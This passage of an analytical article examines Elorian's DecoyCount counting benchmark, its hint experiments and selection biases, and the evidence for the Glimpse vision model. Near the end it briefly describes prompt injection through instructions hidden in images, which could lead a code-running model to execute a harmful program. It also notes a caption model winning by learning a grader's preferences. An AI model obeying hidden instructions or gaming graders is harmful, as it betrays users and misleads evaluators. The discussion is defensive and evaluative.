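Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which isn't in the paper, soon overtook Astra. On 22 October, Scale Labs ranked it first with 55.4%. The margin of error was about four points for both models, so Argon's 1.8-point lead could easily be chance.

Glimpse isn't among the paper's 25 models either. Elorian released it eight days after the benchmark, according to gen-ai.news' *Elorian’s first AI model wants to reason with images* (2026). It wasn't in the top three on 22 October, and it may never get an official rank, because Scale features a model only the first time its maker encounters the questions, and Elorian helped create them.

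## DecoyCount, a test of why models miscount

Humanity's Sixth Sense couldn't separate models that see badly from models that reason badly about what they see. Elorian's other benchmark is meant to do this for counting. The company built it with Mercor, which recruits people to write and check material for AI developers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DecoyCount* that models often miscount because they choose the wrong way to count, even when they could have counted correctly. Dai and Yang are among the 16 authors, 12 of whom work at Elorian.

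To count the objects in a picture, a model has to find them, decide what counts as one, leave out reflections and pictures of them, and go through the rest without skipping or repeating any. A wrong total doesn't show which step failed, so the team looked for pictures that suggest a particular wrong number. A model's answer would then show which mistake it made.

The benchmark came out in October 2026 with 1,586 pictures. A revision of 9 November has 1,660 pictures and almost the same results.

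### Six bottles in a pack marked 24

One picture shows six bottles in packaging printed with the number 24. The plain question is how many bottles there are. Before testing any model, the team recorded 24 as the decoy, a wrong count that the scene suggests. An answer of 24 almost certainly comes from the packaging, while seven is probably a miscount.

The model also gets the same picture and question with a hint, which Zhang and colleagues call an alignment cue. For printed numbers, the hint is "Ignore numbers written in the image," which gives the counting rule but not the answer. A model that answers 24 without the hint and six with it could evidently see and count the bottles all along.

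A third version puts the count in a realistic scenario without stating the rule. For the bottles, it might ask how many guests can have two each. The right answer would be three, but a model that used the number on the packaging would answer twelve. In one of the benchmark's actual scenarios, someone wants to give each friend two CDs, and the scene includes a reflected CD. The purpose makes clear that the reflection doesn't count, because it can't be given away. About half of the scenario questions also include a second picture.

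The team scored the answers in three ways. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the true count exactly. The decoy rate is the share that match a recorded decoy. The third measure compares accuracy on the plain question with accuracy when the model has the hint:

reasoning-alignment gap = accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 43.17% of the plain questions right and 65.26% with the hint, a gap of 22.09 percentage points. Its decoy rate fell from 40.00% to 16.71%, while other wrong answers went from 16.8% to 18.0%. The hint therefore helped Astra avoid decoys but did not reduce its ordinary miscounts overall.

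### The scores of six models

Each score is an average of three runs. Glimpse, Elorian's own model, isn't among the six.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Gap | Decoy rate without hint | Decoy rate with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.2% | 65.3% | 22.1 | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.7% | 44.5% | 11.8 | 36.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 28.3% | 49.9% | 21.6 | 50.0% | 25.3% |
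| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 25.3% | 38.6% | 13.3 | 39.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.2% | 38.0% | 12.8 | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.2% | 32.9% | 15.7 | 55.0% | 36.3% |

Every model except Astra gave a decoy more often than the right answer. With the hints, Astra corrected its answer on 437 pictures but got 71 wrong that it had previously got right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the figures were 354 and 134.

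With the hint, ordinary miscounts rose by one to five points in all six models. Some models presumably stopped giving the decoy answer but then miscounted the objects, so a model can have both problems with the same picture.

### Why the scores are so low

These results make the models look much worse at counting than they usually are. Astra scored 84.0% on CountQA, an existing test made of cluttered photographs, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% on Roboflow's pictures of ordinary scenes. Scores on DecoyCount are lower mainly because it includes only pictures that fooled other models.

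The team gave each candidate picture to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For a picture to qualify, all three had to answer the plain question wrongly, and at least one had to give a recorded decoy. Reviewers then checked that the objects were countable and the question was clear. The team kept 1,660 of 2,100 candidates.

The team kept only pictures whose decoy had fooled at least one model, so a high decoy rate is unsurprising. This selection probably enlarges the gap too. On Roboflow's test, Claude Fable 5.2 already gets nearly everything right, so no hint could raise its score by more than 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures don't estimate how well models count ordinary pictures, and the same caution should apply to the size of the gap.

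A model can also fail once by chance. The team chose the pictures partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had gotten them wrong, yet the model got 19.0% right when the team ran it on the finished benchmark. Part of the improvement may come from corrections the team made to counts and images during the review, but some is probably variation between attempts.

Selecting questions by their difficulty for a model can make a test unfair as well as harder. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined this with tests of language understanding. Removing the questions that were easy for a strong model lowered every model's score. It could also change the ranking, and a model never rose in the ranking when the same pretrained model was used for the filtering.

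None of the six models in the table helped select the pictures, but four come from companies whose models did. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, may share weaknesses with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the selection hurts such relatives more than other models, and the results show no obvious sign that it does. Astra, a relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, came first, and Kimi K3, which has no relative among the three models that helped select the pictures, came last.

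The models also rank in nearly the same order as on CountQA. Across nine models, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order, so a large distortion is unlikely. But three of the nine are different sizes of the same Qwen model, which were likely to finish in order of size anyway. Rank correlation also can't show whether some models lost a few more points than others.

Artificial pictures are a smaller worry. The team commissioned photographs and collected openly licensed ones, but also edited or generated images when it couldn't find a suitable scene. These account for 673 of the 1,660:

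| Source of the picture | Pictures | Astra without hint | Astra with hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned photographs | 432 | 53.0% | 70.1% | 17.1 |
| Existing pictures, unaltered | 555 | 41.1% | 67.2% | 26.1 |
| Edited or generated pictures | 673 | 37.6% | 61.7% | 24.1 |

Editing made the pictures harder, but the largest gap was on existing, unedited pictures. Image editing therefore doesn't explain the hint's effect.

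### Which mistakes a hint repairs

Zhang and colleagues sorted the decoys into seven types before they collected any pictures. They then averaged the results for each type across the six models:

| Type | What misleads the model | Without hint | With hint | Gap | Wrong answers that match a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A reflection, screen or picture repeats an object | 30.2% | 61.1% | 30.9 | 77.5% |
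| Text | A printed number looks like the answer | 31.1% | 54.6% | 23.6 | 82.8% |
| Wrong unit | Groups, containers or parts are easy to count instead | 24.2% | 44.8% | 20.6 | 65.8% |
| Prior | A familiar thing normally has a different number | 22.7% | 41.2% | 18.5 | 76.3% |
| Lookalike | Similar objects stand among the real ones | 28.6% | 40.0% | 11.4 | 60.5% |
| Structure | A regular row or grid hides an irregularity | 33.3% | 39.2% | 5.9 | 48.6% |
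| Estimate | There are many objects, or they are scattered | 31.1% | 32.8% | 1.7 | 21.4% |

Each type has between 222 and 291 pictures, and some pictures belong to more than one. There are 2,203 decoys in total.

The hint works best when the difficulty is deciding what to count. Once told to leave out the reflection, ignore the label or count single bottles instead of packs, the model can often count correctly. The hint works worst on crowded pictures, where it amounts to an instruction to count properly instead of estimating. No model gained more than 3.4 points on those. Most of the wrong answers on crowded pictures didn't match a decoy, which suggests that the models had lost count or couldn't make out every object.

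The contrast is clearest for Astra. Without a hint, it counted correctly in 59% of the crowded pictures but only 26% of those with duplicates. With the hint, its score on duplicates rose to 70%. A model that can count a crowded scene can easily see a few apples and their reflections, so poor vision probably doesn't explain most of its errors on duplicates.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that vision-language models can have the right count and still miscount because they fail to use it. None of these researchers worked on DecoyCount, so the paper is useful independent support.

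These results complicate part of Elorian's case. Dai thinks models do badly with pictures because they reason in words, but the models could act on a hint, which is a short sentence, without drawing anything. The errors that hints fix therefore don't show that models need to generate images. The crowded scenes are better evidence for Elorian, because a model could mark each object as it counted, as a child does by pointing.

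Marking objects doesn't reliably fix miscounting, however. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a separate study of counting, gave models simple tools for marking what they had counted. One mid-ranking model could then count fifty dots exactly, where it had previously guessed, but most of the others did no better or got worse. The marks did show what had gone wrong, such as a model pointing imprecisely or losing track. Besides giving its model the ability to draw, Elorian would need to train it to mark objects accurately and check the result.

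### Whether any hint would do

A hint might help simply because it makes the model take more care. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried two other kinds of hint on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra. One was a general instruction to count carefully. The other gave a real counting rule unrelated to the picture's decoy, which would be like telling the model to ignore reflections when looking at the bottles.

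| Hint | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 43.2% |
| Count carefully | 34.5% | 46.0% |
| A rule for a different problem | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| The right rule | 44.5% | 65.3% |

The unsuitable hints gave at most 18% of the improvement that the right hint did. Longer thinking doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini used about 6,260 tokens per question whether it was told to count carefully or given the right rule.

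Pictures with printed numbers were a partial exception, since any of the hints raised accuracy on them by roughly ten points or more. Perhaps being told to count is enough to stop a model from copying a label. Only the hint with the right rule gave the full improvement, though, and unsuitable hints hardly helped with duplicates.

### Larger models and longer thinking

The paper claims that better models often have larger gaps. Astra has both the highest accuracy and the largest gap in the main comparison, but the six models differ in too many ways to show why. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

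From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 19.4% without the hint and from 22.9% to 32.7% with it. The gap grew from 8.8 to 13.4 points. Decoy answers also rose from 43.8% to 50.7%, while other wrong answers fell from 42.2% to 29.9%.

They then took another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and varied how long it could think:

| Limit on thinking | Without hint | With hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
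| No thinking | 12.7% | 21.6% | 9.0 |
| 1,920 tokens | 18.9% | 36.9% | 18.1 |
| 6,048 tokens | 25.0% | 44.9% | 19.8 |
| 30,000 tokens | 26.3% | 48.0% | 21.7 |
| No limit | 27.2% | 48.0% | 20.8 |

Thinking more than doubled both accuracy and the gap. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that greater ability doesn't make a model better at choosing how to count.

That conclusion seems right, but the gap can grow without models getting worse at choosing the rule, because being given the right rule helps a model more when it can count. Suppose a model chooses the right rule 60% of the time and then counts correctly 20% of the time. It will get 12% right on its own and 20% if it is always given the rule, a gap of 8 points. If its counting improves to 50% and it still chooses the right rule 60% of the time, its scores become 30% and 50%, and the gap grows to 20 points.

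The Qwen results look much like this. The model's accuracy on the plain question was 59% of its accuracy with the hint without thinking, and 57% with unlimited thinking. Across the three sizes of Qwen3.5, the proportion went from 61% for the smallest to 59% for the largest. Both experiments suggest that the choice of rule stayed about the same while the counting improved.

The same calculation changes the comparison between companies. Astra achieves 66% of its hinted accuracy without help, about the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash does best at 74%, and Kimi K3 does worst at 52%, although Kimi K3's gap is smaller than Astra's. Astra's gap is large mostly because it counts well when it knows what to count.

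### Code and a tool that outlines objects

Code let models solve many of BabyVision's puzzles, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would also help with decoys. They let three models write and run code, and also gave one of them SAM3, a model from Meta. The Decoder's *New AI model called Count Anything does exactly what it says* describes SAM3 as able to process images and text together. SAM3 is useful for counting because it can outline the separate objects in a picture that match a description.

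| Model | Tools | Without hint | With hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | None | 27.3% | 46.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Code | 35.7% | 57.7% | 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 32.9% | 44.9% | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Code | 31.8% | 46.2% | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | None | 28.3% | 47.8% | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Code | 30.0% | 56.6% | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Code and SAM3 | 33.6% | 55.7% | 22.1 |

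Code widened the gap for all three models. It clearly helped GPT-6 Sol, but without a hint it made little difference to the other two. A program can count shapes accurately and still include the reflections, so it makes sense that code helped Qwen most when the model already knew the rule.

GPT-6 Sol and Opus improved by only about 2.5 points, and each tool result comes from a single run. Two runs of the same model can differ by about two points by chance. Using code also lengthens a model's reasoning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the programs.

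Adding SAM3 to code narrowed Qwen's gap by 4.5 points, mostly because Qwen answered the plain question better, which is the improvement a user would want. The gap narrowed most on crowded scenes (10.8 points) and on rows and grids (8.6). SAM3 probably helps there because it picks out individual objects whether or not the model is told to count them one by one. But Qwen still had a wider gap with both tools than with neither, and it still got two-thirds of the plain questions wrong.

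This modestly supports Dai's view that older kinds of computer vision tools could make a visual reasoning model more reliable. It also means Elorian has to beat a cheaper alternative, since SAM3 already exists and any developer can attach it to a model that reasons in text.

### Whether the questions were simply unclear

The hint may clarify the question rather than correct a model's reasoning. If three apples lie in front of a mirror and someone asks how many apples there are, three is the sensible answer. But a model that outputs six may have interpreted the question as being about all the apples shown in the picture. Telling it to leave out reflections would then clear up a misunderstanding.

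Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence of this themselves. They changed "are there" to "are visible" in nearly all the questions and ran Gemini 3.8 Flash again. Its accuracy rose 6.69 points, from 32.9% to 39.6%, as 246 wrong answers became right and 135 right answers became wrong. The proper hints had raised the same model's accuracy by 11.8 points, so changing one word produced more than half that gain.

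The effect was greatest on pictures with printed numbers, where accuracy rose by 19.8 points, compared with 23.7 for the proper hint. One possible reason is that a pack of bottles marked 24 could contain some the photograph doesn't show, so 24 is a defensible answer to how many bottles there are, but not to how many are visible. On crowded scenes, the new wording lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, perhaps because the model began to leave out partly hidden objects.

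The team sees this sensitivity as a form of the same problem, because a small change in wording shouldn't alter which objects a model counts. That is a fair complaint when the two wordings mean the same thing, but Zhang and colleagues concede that here they can differ in meaning. They tried the new wording only on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the smallest gap of the six models, so the new wording may explain less of Astra's gap.

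The scenario version is the main reply to the objection that models fail because the plain question is vague. If that were so, a realistic purpose should fix most of the failures, but models gave the right answer in the scenario for only about 12% to 33% of the pictures they had previously miscounted, depending on the type. Astra's overall accuracy was 43.1% with the scenarios, almost exactly the same as without them.

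The scenarios are harder, though, because they add arithmetic and often a second picture, so a model can count correctly and still get the final answer wrong. Models failed the scenario version for a third to a half of the pictures they had counted correctly in the plain version, depending on the type. The rescue rates therefore understate how often the added context corrected the count.

With duplicates, models got the scenario right for 66% of the pictures they had already counted correctly and 33% of those they had miscounted. As a rough adjustment, if a correct count leads to a correct final answer 66% of the time, the models must have counted correctly in about half of the earlier failures. Some of those correct counts were luck on a second attempt. The same calculation gives 22% for crowded scenes, where a purpose clarifies almost nothing.

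With that subtracted, the scenario seems to have fixed about 28% of the duplicate failures by making the question clearer, compared with a net 44% for the hint. Unclear wording could therefore account for more than half of the gap on duplicates, the type with the largest gap.

For printed numbers, the adjusted figure is 25%, barely above chance, while the hint fixed a net 34%. This looks better for Zhang and colleagues, but a scenario may not remove the ambiguity in these pictures. Someone planning drinks for a party could still reasonably assume that a pack marked 24 holds 24 bottles. Changing the wording to "are visible" does remove the ambiguity, and it solved most of the problem for Gemini.

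The gap is best understood as a measure of how often a model fails to count what the person asking had in mind. This weakness matters because people rarely say that they don't want reflections counted. But it is different from an inability to reason about a picture, and training a model on more questions like these might fix it without changing how the model reasons.

### The missing human score

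Zhang and colleagues don't report how well people do on DecoyCount. Reviewers counted the objects without seeing the recorded answers, settled their disagreements and removed questions they found ambiguous, so people can evidently agree on the intended counts. But the paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed, and unlike ordinary test-takers, they could discuss or discard difficult cases.

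The corrections suggest that the counting is hard even for people. During the review, the team changed the recorded count for 121 of the 1,660 pictures, or about one in fourteen. The annotators who wrote the original counts made these mistakes despite knowing what trap each picture contained. A typical person would probably do far better than Astra's 43%, but might not reach the 93.1% that people scored on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

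Testing people could also settle most of the argument about whether the questions are unclear. The team could give the plain questions to one group and the hinted ones to another. If both groups did equally well, the wording would be clear enough, and Astra's 22-point gap would come from the model itself. If the hint raised people's scores by ten points, unclear wording could account for nearly half of Astra's gap.

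## Glimpse, the first model, and the evidence for it

Elorian released its model Glimpse on 16 October 2026. It takes images and video and answers in text, so a user can ask it to read a value off a scientific chart or caption a short clip. Glimpse's best result is on the DecoyCount benchmark, though it isn't one of the six models in DecoyCount's main comparison.

### A scratch space for pictures

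Elorian gave Glimpse what the company calls a "visual scratch space", according to 林. While it reasons, Glimpse can look at the original picture or video again, crop details from it or run code to analyse it.

Cropping helps when the encoder has lost detail. If a model like Muse Glimmer crops a 12-megapixel photograph to a quarter of its width and height and encodes that part separately, each vector covers a square about 14 pixels wide instead of 54, so what looked like a smudge at the back of a bar may turn out to be two bottles.

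Running code is more flexible. A program can measure a gap, compare two regions pixel by pixel, or put a cross on each bottle the model has already counted. If the model then takes the marked picture as input, it is using something close to what Dai has called a visual scratchpad.

But none of this requires the model to generate an image itself, which was the distinctive part of Dai's plan. 林 points out that OpenAI added similar cropping and zooming to its o-series models in 2025. From Elorian's description, Glimpse looks more like a model with tools like VISTA's built in than one that redraws a wheelchair at each step down a hallway. Han and colleagues got large improvements from those tools without training a model. Elorian can add training that teaches its model when a second look is worthwhile.

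Dai gave a more ambitious example at the release. He said people can assemble IKEA furniture from the diagrams alone, while AI models can't, because they have no intuitive grasp of icons and symbols. Following those diagrams means working out how the parts move between one drawing and the next, so enlarging the drawings would help only a little.

### Access and price

Reports differ on who can use Glimpse, with some describing free access and others a waiting list. 林 published a per-token price on 17 October, the day after the release, so Elorian already meant to charge for at least some use. These accounts could all be true, since AI companies often offer a free trial while gradually admitting paying developers. Elorian had planned to offer an API by the end of 2026, and the published price suggests it was on schedule.

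Glimpse costs $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, according to the software developer Simon Willison, or almost 17 times as much.

This difference matters most for the customers Elorian wants, who have large amounts of video. Suppose a model processes one frame per second and each frame takes 308 tokens, as a small picture did in Han and colleagues' experiments. An hour of video would then cost about $0.67 with Glimpse and $11 with Astra. An archive of 10,000 hours would cost about $6,700 and $111,000, respectively.

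Those figures cover a single look at each frame, but Glimpse's selling point is that it looks again. Long reasoning can also erase a price advantage. On DecoyCount's plain questions, Astra averaged 2,581 tokens of output, which cost about 13 cents per question. Glimpse would have to generate about 43,000 tokens, roughly 17 times as many, for its output to cost the same. That is possible, since two Claude models used roughly that many per task on Humanity's Sixth Sense when they had tools.

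Astra is also one of the most expensive models to compare with. In Roboflow's counting test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 1.1 cents per picture, half as much as Claude Fable 5.2, and scored almost the same. A customer on a budget would compare Glimpse with models like Gemini 4 Neon.

### What Glimpse is supposed to do better

Elorian is the source of most of the performance claims for Glimpse. The table lists those that name a task and a rival:

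| Test | Glimpse | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about scientific charts | Better, by Elorian's evaluation | GPT-6 Astra |
| Captions for short videos | Better, by Elorian's evaluation | GPT-6 Astra |
| DecoyCount, plain questions | 50.48% | GPT-6 Astra, 43.17% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 46.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% |
| Ten game boards, in an outside trial | 8 right | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 5 right |

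In July, three months before the release, Dai had made a claim even vaguer than the first two. He said that Elorian's model beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on some tests but declined to name them, so nobody can check the claim. Gemini 3 Pro was also a weak comparison by then, because newer models had scored far higher on BabyVision, though with the help of Python.

The claim about scientific charts is more interesting, because Astra is good at scientific images. 林's article includes neither scores for it nor the name of the test, so the size of the lead is unknown. Artificial Analysis' VIALS-AA would be a good test of the claim, because Elorian had no part in writing or marking it.

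Captions are harder to judge because two captions for the same clip can both be accurate, and a grader who likes detail will prefer the longer one. A model can win by learning the grader's preferences without recognizing any more of what is in the video. The result would be more convincing if Elorian published the clips, both models' captions and the grading instructions.

Elorian also cites two robotics tests, ERQA and WGO Bench. ERQA, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, has 400 multiple-choice questions about scenes a robot might face, such as which way its arm should move. With so few questions, chance can shift a score by four or five points, so a small lead would mean little. A good score also wouldn't show that a model is fast enough for a robot, which has to decide what to do many times a minute. A model that stops to crop a picture and run code may be too slow.

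### The lead on DecoyCount

The DecoyCount score is Elorian's strongest result because it is exact, comes from a public test, and is 7.3 points higher than Astra's. In a single run on the 1,660-picture version of the benchmark, Glimpse counted correctly in 838 pictures, about 121 more than Astra's average.

A lead of that size is too large to be luck. With 1,660 pictures, the sampling error on Glimpse's score is about 2.4 points either way. Scores also vary a little between runs, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, each model's three runs differed by at most about 2.5 points on the plain questions.

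Elorian's part in writing the test is a bigger concern. Dai has said the company kept the test images out of Glimpse's training, in which case Glimpse couldn't have memorised the answers. But Elorian's researchers helped devise the types of trap, and anyone who knows the types can produce thousands of other pictures with mirrors and misleading labels. Chen and colleagues found with BabyVision that training on similar puzzles helps.

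There is no evidence that Elorian trained Glimpse this way, and doing so wouldn't be cheating. Customers would welcome a model that had learned to leave out reflections. But the lead would then come from well-chosen training data and wouldn't require a new way of reasoning about pictures.

Telling Astra the right counting rule raised its score by 22 points, to 65.3%. That gain is three times Glimpse's lead over Astra without the hint, so a model that saw and counted no better than Astra could match Glimpse just by choosing the right rule somewhat more often. Astra's score with the hint is also well above Glimpse's 50.5%, so a user who knows what might go wrong can get better results from Astra by adding a sentence to the question, if the higher price is acceptable.

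The choice of pictures could also favour Glimpse, because each picture had to be one that three rival models got wrong, including a relative of Astra. Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 weren't used to select the pictures either, but they scored lower than Astra, so being left out of the selection clearly isn't enough to do well. It could still have raised Glimpse's score by a few points, since Qwen and Kimi may be worse at counting.

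Glimpse's score on an ordinary counting test such as CountQA would help explain its advantage on DecoyCount. Astra got 84.0% on CountQA, and across the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, each extra point on CountQA went with about 1.1 extra points on DecoyCount. To fit that pattern, Glimpse would need about 91% on CountQA. A score near that would suggest it is better at counting. If it scored 75%, its advantage would be specific to DecoyCount, either because it handles traps unusually well or because the benchmark suits it.

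Other groups have also made tests with traps. Zhang and colleagues describe two of them. VLMBias uses pictures of familiar things, edited so that the visible number differs from the usual one. HoloCount has 2,480 questions, including some with distracting objects and some with nothing to count. If Glimpse beat Astra on those too, Elorian's role in DecoyCount would hardly matter.

### Whether Astra had a fair chance

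Astra scored 43.17% without tools, whereas Glimpse can normally crop pictures and run code. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Astra with code, but using code raised the accuracy of a related model, GPT-6 Sol, by 8.4 points. The same improvement would put Astra at 51.6%, slightly ahead of Glimpse.

Astra might not improve that much, since the other two models hardly benefited from code when Zhang and colleagues tested them with it on the plain questions. But it might, so the lead is doubtful evidence that Glimpse is the better model. Running Astra with code would be an easy way to check.

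Astra may also have used less reasoning than it could have. Zhang and colleagues ran the models from OpenAI and other companies on their default settings, and Astra used 2,581 tokens per question, about half as many as Gemini 3.8 Flash. More reasoning doubled one Qwen model's accuracy on this benchmark, though most of the gain came from the first few thousand tokens.

Some of this doesn't matter to customers, because Glimpse comes with its tools, costs far less than Astra and got more answers right than Astra did on its default settings. But testing whether Elorian has found a better way to reason about pictures requires a comparison in which both models have the same tools and similar reasoning time.

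On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Elorian's other benchmark, Glimpse scored 46.4%, 7.2 points below Astra. That gap is almost exactly the size of Glimpse's lead over Astra on DecoyCount. The score is still impressive for a cheap model from a company of 18 people. It would have put Glimpse third among the models in Guo and colleagues' paper, almost level with GPT-6.1 Sol and slightly above Claude Opus 5.5.

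The result also makes it less likely that Elorian simply does well on any test it helps to write. Still, Humanity's Sixth Sense would be harder to prepare for, because its questions have so little in common. One question in Elorian's launch quiz shows horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the weight. They are, because they are taut, but Astra and two other models answered on every attempt that the chains hung slack. Glimpse's scratch space ought to help with this question, because a closer look at the chains might have been enough. Other questions depend on reading a gesture or guessing what happened before the picture, and cropping helps less with those.

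### Ten game boards

An outside trial tested Glimpse and Gemini 3.8 Flash on ten game boards, which was suitable because Dai's doubts about AI began with a photograph of a board game. Glimpse got eight right and Gemini 3.8 Flash got five. The trial is more independent than Elorian's own tests, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is a more natural comparison for a cheap model than Astra is.

But ten boards are far too few to show that one model is better than the other. If the two were equally good and got 13 of their 20 answers right in total, randomly dividing those 13 right answers between them would produce a gap of three or more boards, in either direction, about 35% of the time.

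If both models saw the same ten boards, the fairest comparison uses only the boards that one solved and the other didn't. In the best case for Glimpse, it solved all five boards that Gemini solved and three more, so only those three count. If the models were equally good, one of them would still win all three a quarter of the time by chance.

The trial doesn't show that the models are equal either. Glimpse's true success rate on boards like these could be between about 45% and 97%, and Gemini's between about 19% and 81%. If the real rates were 80% and 50%, a tester would need about 40 boards for each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Photographing 40 boards would take an afternoon. Ideally they would come from several games, since ten photographs of the same game mostly test whether a model knows that game.

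### How to find out what the scratch space adds

Even if Glimpse is better than its rivals at some tasks, the scratch space may not be the reason. Dai planned to start from a model someone else had pretrained, so much of Glimpse's ability probably came from that model. Elorian's training data could account for more of it. Comparing Glimpse with the original model would show what Elorian's work added in total.

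Elorian could measure the effect of the scratch space by testing Glimpse with and without it on the same questions, allowing the same number of tokens. To learn whether making images helps, it would also have to test the steps separately, first letting the model only look again and crop, then letting it run code, and finally letting it draw on the picture or generate a new one. A score that rose only at the last stage would be good evidence for Dai's theory.

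Elorian doesn't seem to have published such a test for Glimpse. It did publish something similar for a different model in the DecoyCount paper, and the results show why the details matter:

| Set-up for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 28.3% |
| Inside agent software, with no usable image tool | 21.7% |
| The same kind of software, with code | 30.0% |

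Code seems to have added more than eight points compared with the software that had no usable tool, but less than two compared with the model on its own. The software itself lowered the model's score, and most of the gain from code offset that loss.

Glimpse could have the same problem. If it has learned to rely on cropping, it may do badly when it can't crop, which would make the scratch space look more valuable than it is. The fairest solution is to train a second copy of Glimpse on the same material without a scratch space. This is expensive, but perhaps affordable for a company that says it needs only a few million dollars for post-training.

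An easier check would be to use a dummy version of the tool that returned the whole picture again, unchanged, whenever Glimpse tried to crop it. The model would take as many steps as usual but get no new information from them. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea when they gave models hints that didn't fit the picture. If Glimpse did just as well with the dummy tool, its gains would come from longer reasoning.

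Researchers could also tamper with the scratch space. If Glimpse had marked eight bottles and they removed one of the crosses, it would count that bottle again and answer nine if it relied on its marks. If it still answered eight, it would be counting some other way, and the picture might contribute little to the answer.

### Where Glimpse's extra points came from

Elorian could learn a good deal without a new experiment by breaking down Glimpse's DecoyCount score by type of trap. A scratch space should help most with crowded pictures and irregular rows and grids, where a model has to keep track of each object, and less with reflections and printed numbers.

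Astra's results on the plain questions show how much room there is for improvement in each type:

| Type of trap | Astra's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Irregularity in a row or grid | 61.7% |
| Crowded or scattered objects | 59.3% |
| Misleading printed number | 52.5% |
| Familiar thing with an unusual number | 37.5% |
| Similar objects among the real ones | 34.4% |
| Groups or parts that are easier to count | 31.4% |
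| Reflections and other duplicates | 26.4% |

The first two types together account for at most 515 of the 1,660 pictures. If Glimpse's entire lead of 121 pictures came from those, it would have had to score at least 23 points higher than Astra on them, or about 84%. A model that marks what it counts could do that, but it would be a very large jump. More likely, Glimpse also does better on some of the other types, where a good choice of training examples would be the simplest explanation.

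### Customers, outside tests and safety

Roboflow's counting test would be one of the quickest ways for an outsider to check Glimpse, and running all of it costs only about $1.55 at Claude Fable 5.2's price per picture. Glimpse isn't among the four leading models Roboflow names in its 19 November results, but Roboflow may not have tested it.

Elorian doesn't seem to have announced any customers for Glimpse by early December. 林 lists the kinds of organisation Elorian wants as customers but names no buyers. If a large media company reported how many of several thousand clips Glimpse had labelled wrongly, that would be better evidence than another benchmark score, because nobody would have chosen the clips for a test.

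The low price also means Elorian needs a lot of business. At $0.67 for an hour of video, it would have to process about 1.5 million hours to earn its first $1 million from input tokens. Charges for the answers would bring in more revenue, but many customers would pay less than the list price.

There also seems to be no published safety testing of Glimpse, which can run code while it examines pictures that strangers may have made. Someone could hide an instruction in a picture, such as in the small print on a poster, and a model that mistook it for the user's request might run a harmful program. Language models have had this weakness for years, usually with text on web pages. DecoyCount suggests that printed text in a picture can also strongly influence a model, since Kimi K3 gave a decoy answer for 84% of the pictures with misleading numbers. Copying a number is very different from obeying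 an instruction, but it would be sensible to test for both.

Video archives raise a different problem because they show many people who never agreed to have a model analyze them. A buyer would want to know whether Glimpse will identify a stranger from their face or infer their health or religion. Elorian also hopes a later model will control robots. Elorian would then need to show how often that model misjudges distances and whether it stops the robot when its confidence is low.
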